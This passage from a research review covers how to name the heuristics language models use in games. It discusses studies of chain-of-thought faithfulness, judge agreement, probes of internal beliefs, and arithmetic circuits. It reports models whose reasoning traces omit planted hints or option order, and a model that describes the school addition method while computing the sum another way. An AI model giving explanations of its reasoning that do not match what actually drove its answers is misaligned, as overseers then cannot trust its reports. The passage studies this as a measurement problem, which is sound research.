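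Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of traces that acknowledged them ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A trace is much better evidence for some models than for others. The choice of text also matters, because a keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers written for the user.

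Reasoning traces can leave out influences on a model's answer, such as the order of the options. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier work by Turpin and colleagues in which reordering multiple-choice options affected models' answers without a matching change in their stated reasoning. "Picks the first option" can therefore be the right name for a model's rule even if no trace mentions the order.

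Hint experiments work because the researcher plants the cause and so knows what it is. A researcher can do the same in a game by moving 15 to the top of the list, finding the runs in which this changes the answer, and checking how many of those traces mention the order. That share gives a rough idea of how far to trust the same model's traces when nobody has planted the cause.

Contradictions are another warning sign. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats reasoning as suspect if a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions and argues differently for it each time. The original and reversed 11-20 games allow a similar check, since 11 guarantees the smallest payment in the original and the largest in the reversed version. If a model answers 11 in both games and each time calls it the safe choice, safety can't be the reason in the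 original game.

Researchers can also edit the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, added mistakes to models' reasoning or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. In the 11-20 game, a researcher could take a trace in which the model works out the range 15 to 20 and picks the lowest number, change the range to 13 to 20, and let the model finish. An answer of 13 would mean the written range affects the choice. If the answer is still 15, the tie-break in the trace probably didn't produce it. Researchers have to run the test separately for each game, and can run it only on models whose traces they can edit.

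### Turning traces into counts

Using hundreds of traces as evidence requires sorting them by the reason stated in each, and the sorting method can change the result. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), also by Young, applies three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search counted 74.4 per cent of the traces as acknowledging the hint. Adding a panel of language-model judges to the search raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the only judge and told to require that the hint play a real part in the reasoning, gave 69.7 per cent. The last two methods differed by 30.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B. Sonnet's figure was the higher of the two for OLMo-3.1-32B and Seed-1.6-Flash, so we can't correct for the difference by subtracting a constant.

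The keyword figure isn't necessarily the most accurate just because it falls between the other two. A search for "Nash" counts a trace that mentions the equilibrium only to dismiss it, and misses one that derives all six probabilities without using the word. These errors can cancel out in the total even when many traces are mislabeled. Counting the word would also have given the wrong name to most of DeepSeek V3's play in the 2025 study.

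Two judges can also report similar totals while disagreeing about which traces belong in them. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

p_o is the share of traces on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given each judge's overall rate of "yes" answers. Suppose two judges read 100 traces and decide whether each one gives "it is the lowest number" as the reason for the choice.

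| | Common reason | Less common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say yes | 70 | 40 |
| Only judge A says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only judge B says yes | 15 | 15 |
| Both judges say no | 5 | 35 |
| Agreement | 75 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Agreement expected by chance | 71 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Kappa | 0.14 | 0.50 |

In the left column, judge A labels 80 traces "yes" and judge B labels 85, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71. Kappa is then only (0.75 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71) = 0.14, although the judges agree on three traces out of four. In Young's data, kappa between two of the methods was as low as 0.06 for hints in which the user suggests an answer. Because kappa depends on how common the label is, researchers should also publish the full table.

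High agreement among judges doesn't guarantee correct labels. Judges built on the same language model may make the same mistakes, so a panel should include different models and some people. To measure accuracy, the researcher can mix in traces where the reason for the model's choice is known, for example from runs in which the prompt told it to pick the lowest number.

The judges should also work blind. A judge who can see that the model answered 11 can easily read an endpoint rule into an ambiguous trace. Zhang and Sarkar therefore hid the final choice from their judge. In a study of load, the judge also shouldn't know which version of the game was the hard one. The researcher should write and define the labels before reading the traces. The definitions should separate mentioning the lowest number from choosing it because it is the lowest. The labels should include "another reason" and "no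 clear reason", because without them the judge has to assign every trace to a rule the researcher already had in mind.

### Beliefs inside the model and beliefs in its words

Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internals as well as the text it writes. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game. In the simplest, the model chose between two actions, A and B, against an opponent who chose A with a fixed probability that the model didn't know. The prompt gave the payoffs and the earlier rounds, and the model had to answer with a single letter. The other games were a larger version of Kuhn poker, in which the opponents' cards are hidden, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to blend in.

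The researchers measured the model's beliefs in two ways. They asked it directly about facts such as how likely the opponent was to choose A. They also recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it answered, and trained linear probes on them. Each probe uses a weighted sum of the activations to predict one fact about the game. The probes were more accurate than the model's own statements for four of the five facts they tested. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to build the probe differently.

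A probe can succeed by doing the calculation itself, so the researchers trained a similar predictor on the raw information in the prompt. This predictor did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves. But it did no better than chance at predicting the game's equilibrium, which the probe could partly recover. The model must have computed something about the equilibrium that wasn't in the prompt.

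These internal beliefs became less reliable over time. Suppose the opponent is one of two types, who choose A with probability 0.28 and 0.63. By Bayes' rule, each time the opponent chooses A, the odds of the second type should be multiplied by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. Early in the game, the internal beliefs changed by about the right amount. Later the changes became too small, and by round 10 their correlation with the correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value.

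The larger gap was between beliefs and actions. When the researchers shifted the activations towards a different belief about the opponent, the model's play moved in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A best response to the internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. That figure exaggerates the shortfall, because it would count even a model that gave the better action a probability of 99 per cent. The size of the loss is more informative, and Llama's play achieved only 34 per cent of the possible improvement in payoff over random play.

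The belief a probe decodes may not be the one the model acts on. In one set of games, the model had to derive each possible opponent's strategy from a payoff table. The probes identified the opponent least accurately in these games, yet Llama chose the best response 94 per cent of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves and the payoffs, without working out which type of opponent it faced.

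They also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model, using only its stated beliefs, because its activations aren't public. Acting on its stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5 per cent of trials with two actions and 28.1 per cent with three. Part of the difference between these rates comes from the games themselves. With random payoffs, one action is best whatever the opponent does in half of two-action games but in only a ninth of three-action games, so beliefs matter more often when there are three. If all the gains came from games where beliefs matter, the rates within those games would be about 17 and 32 per cent. The rate still nearly doubles, which fits the idea that a harder game makes a model rely on something other than its beliefs.

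A preference for one letter partly explained the open-weight models' choices. When A was the best response to its internal belief, Llama often gave A a probability above 90 per cent. When B was the best response, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. Because A was listed first, "picks the first option" and "picks A" explain this equally well. The researchers then listed B before A, and the extra probability stayed with A. This rules out "picks the first option", but not a preference for whichever letter comes earlier in the alphabet. The researchers used the labels Z and Y when testing beliefs, but they report the test of letter bias only for A and B.

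The name doesn't fit every model either. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards B, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, showed little bias. Stating the belief in the prompt made the open-weight models choose more evenly between the letters but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

### Heuristics inside the model in arithmetic

The clearest internal evidence that language models use unusual heuristics comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open-weight models, mainly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ran the model on this prompt but replaced one component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". The component mattered if the right answer became less likely and the other prompt's answer more likely. They did the same for single neurons,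 the smallest units in the network, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get most answers right.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is highly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and none produces the answer alone. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", something between a general method of subtraction and a memorised table.

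To name a neuron's rule, they first found the problems on which the neuron did most to support the correct answer. They then listed the problems that a candidate rule covers, such as those with a result between 150 and 180, and accepted the name if the two lists overlapped by more than 60 per cent. This gave at least one name to 91 per cent of the important neurons.

They also tested whether the named rules affect the answers. Switching off all the neurons with a given name lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. The drop was generally smaller on other problems. In a second test, they used the names to predict which neurons the model needs for a particular problem. Switching those off lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with other names. These experiments give good evidence that the named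 groups apply the rules they are named after, whereas a match found only by observing the neurons could have been a coincidence.

However, the researchers chose the possible names themselves, and say they may have imposed human categories on the model. The unnamed 9 per cent had no clearly identifiable pattern. A model's least human-like rules may be among the neurons that nobody can describe.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal method with the model's description of that method. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the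 1 and adding the tens.

Haiku gave this explanation after its answer, so it isn't a typical reasoning trace, but it shows why a fluent explanation is a poor basis for naming a rule. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while training separately shaped how it adds. The same could happen with games, since textbooks often explain play in terms of equilibria and undercutting.

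Lindsey and colleagues found the pathways in a simplified copy of the model, then checked their main findings by changing activity in the original. In one prompt, the model had to complete the year of a journal citation by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When they replaced the component for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the answer changed from 1995 to 1998. They caution that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

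### An equivalent test in a game

To test the Endpoint rule in the same way, a researcher needs an open-weight model that reliably chooses the lowest number. The model would play the 11-20 game with ranges of 11-20 and 1-20, which have the same equilibrium. The researcher would look for activity that represents the lower limit and copy it from the 1-20 run into the 11-20 run. If the model follows the lowest-number rule, its answer should change from 11 towards 1. To test whether the model instead chooses the first option, the researcher would copy the activity that represents the first item on the list from runs with a different order.

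Switching off the same components should then make the model choose the lowest number less often in new ranges, without affecting other abilities such as stating the range or choosing the best response to an opponent whose number it knows. If the model loses those abilities too, the components are doing something more general than applying the rule. Repeating the test in easy and hard versions would show whether the components have more influence when the task is harder.

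The study by Sobotka and colleagues is close to this because it changes activity inside a model during a game. However, it targets beliefs, and it identified the letter bias from the model's choices rather than from an internal mechanism. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* also looks inside models, but it is about cooperation. Nikankin and colleagues mention an analysis of a small model that was trained on the board game Othello and predicts legal moves with many separate heuristics, but knowing which moves are legal is different from choosing a good one. None of these studies tests a rule for choosing from a range of numbers under load.

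Long reasoning makes such a test harder. A subtraction answer comes from one pass through the network, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before choosing 11, and the decision could form at any point in them. The simplest starting point is a model that answers at once, but the same model may use a different rule when it reasons first.

### Concepts that experts can learn

A name for a rule that people don't use must still make sense to them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set a demanding standard for this by testing whether experts could learn concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge of chess. Four top grandmasters were shown positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.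 The sample is small, but the result suggests that a concept can be new to experts and still be learnable.

The same approach could test a name for a game heuristic. One group of game theorists would study examples of a model's choices and the proposed name, while another would study only the examples. Both would then predict the model's choices in new games. If the group with the name predicts better, the name adds information that isn't obvious from the examples. The groups have to be scored on their predictions rather than on winning, because a rule such as asking for 11 usually loses money, whereas AlphaZero's concepts come from very strong play.

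### What makes a name usable

A name is usable if it meets these conditions:

- Two people who apply it separately to a new game get the same predicted choice.
- It predicts new games and orderings better than the rival names do.
- It describes no more than the evidence covers. "Chooses the lowest allowed number" is a claim about choices, while "plays safe when confused" is also a claim about a motive and a cause.
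- It comes with the models, reasoning settings and levels of load for which it holds.

To support a claim about a model's motive, researchers need evidence beyond its choices, such as a predicted change in its answer when they edit its reasoning trace or alter its activations.

"Natural focal points" is the 2025 study's name for the minima, maxima and means that models chose. It fails the first condition. In the 11-20 game, the allowed range runs from 11 to 20, with its middle at 15 or 16, and the equilibrium range runs from 15 to 20, with its middle at 17 or 18. The name therefore fits six of the ten numbers (11, 15, 16, 17, 18 and 20), and a player who chose at random would seem to follow it in 60 per cent of runs.
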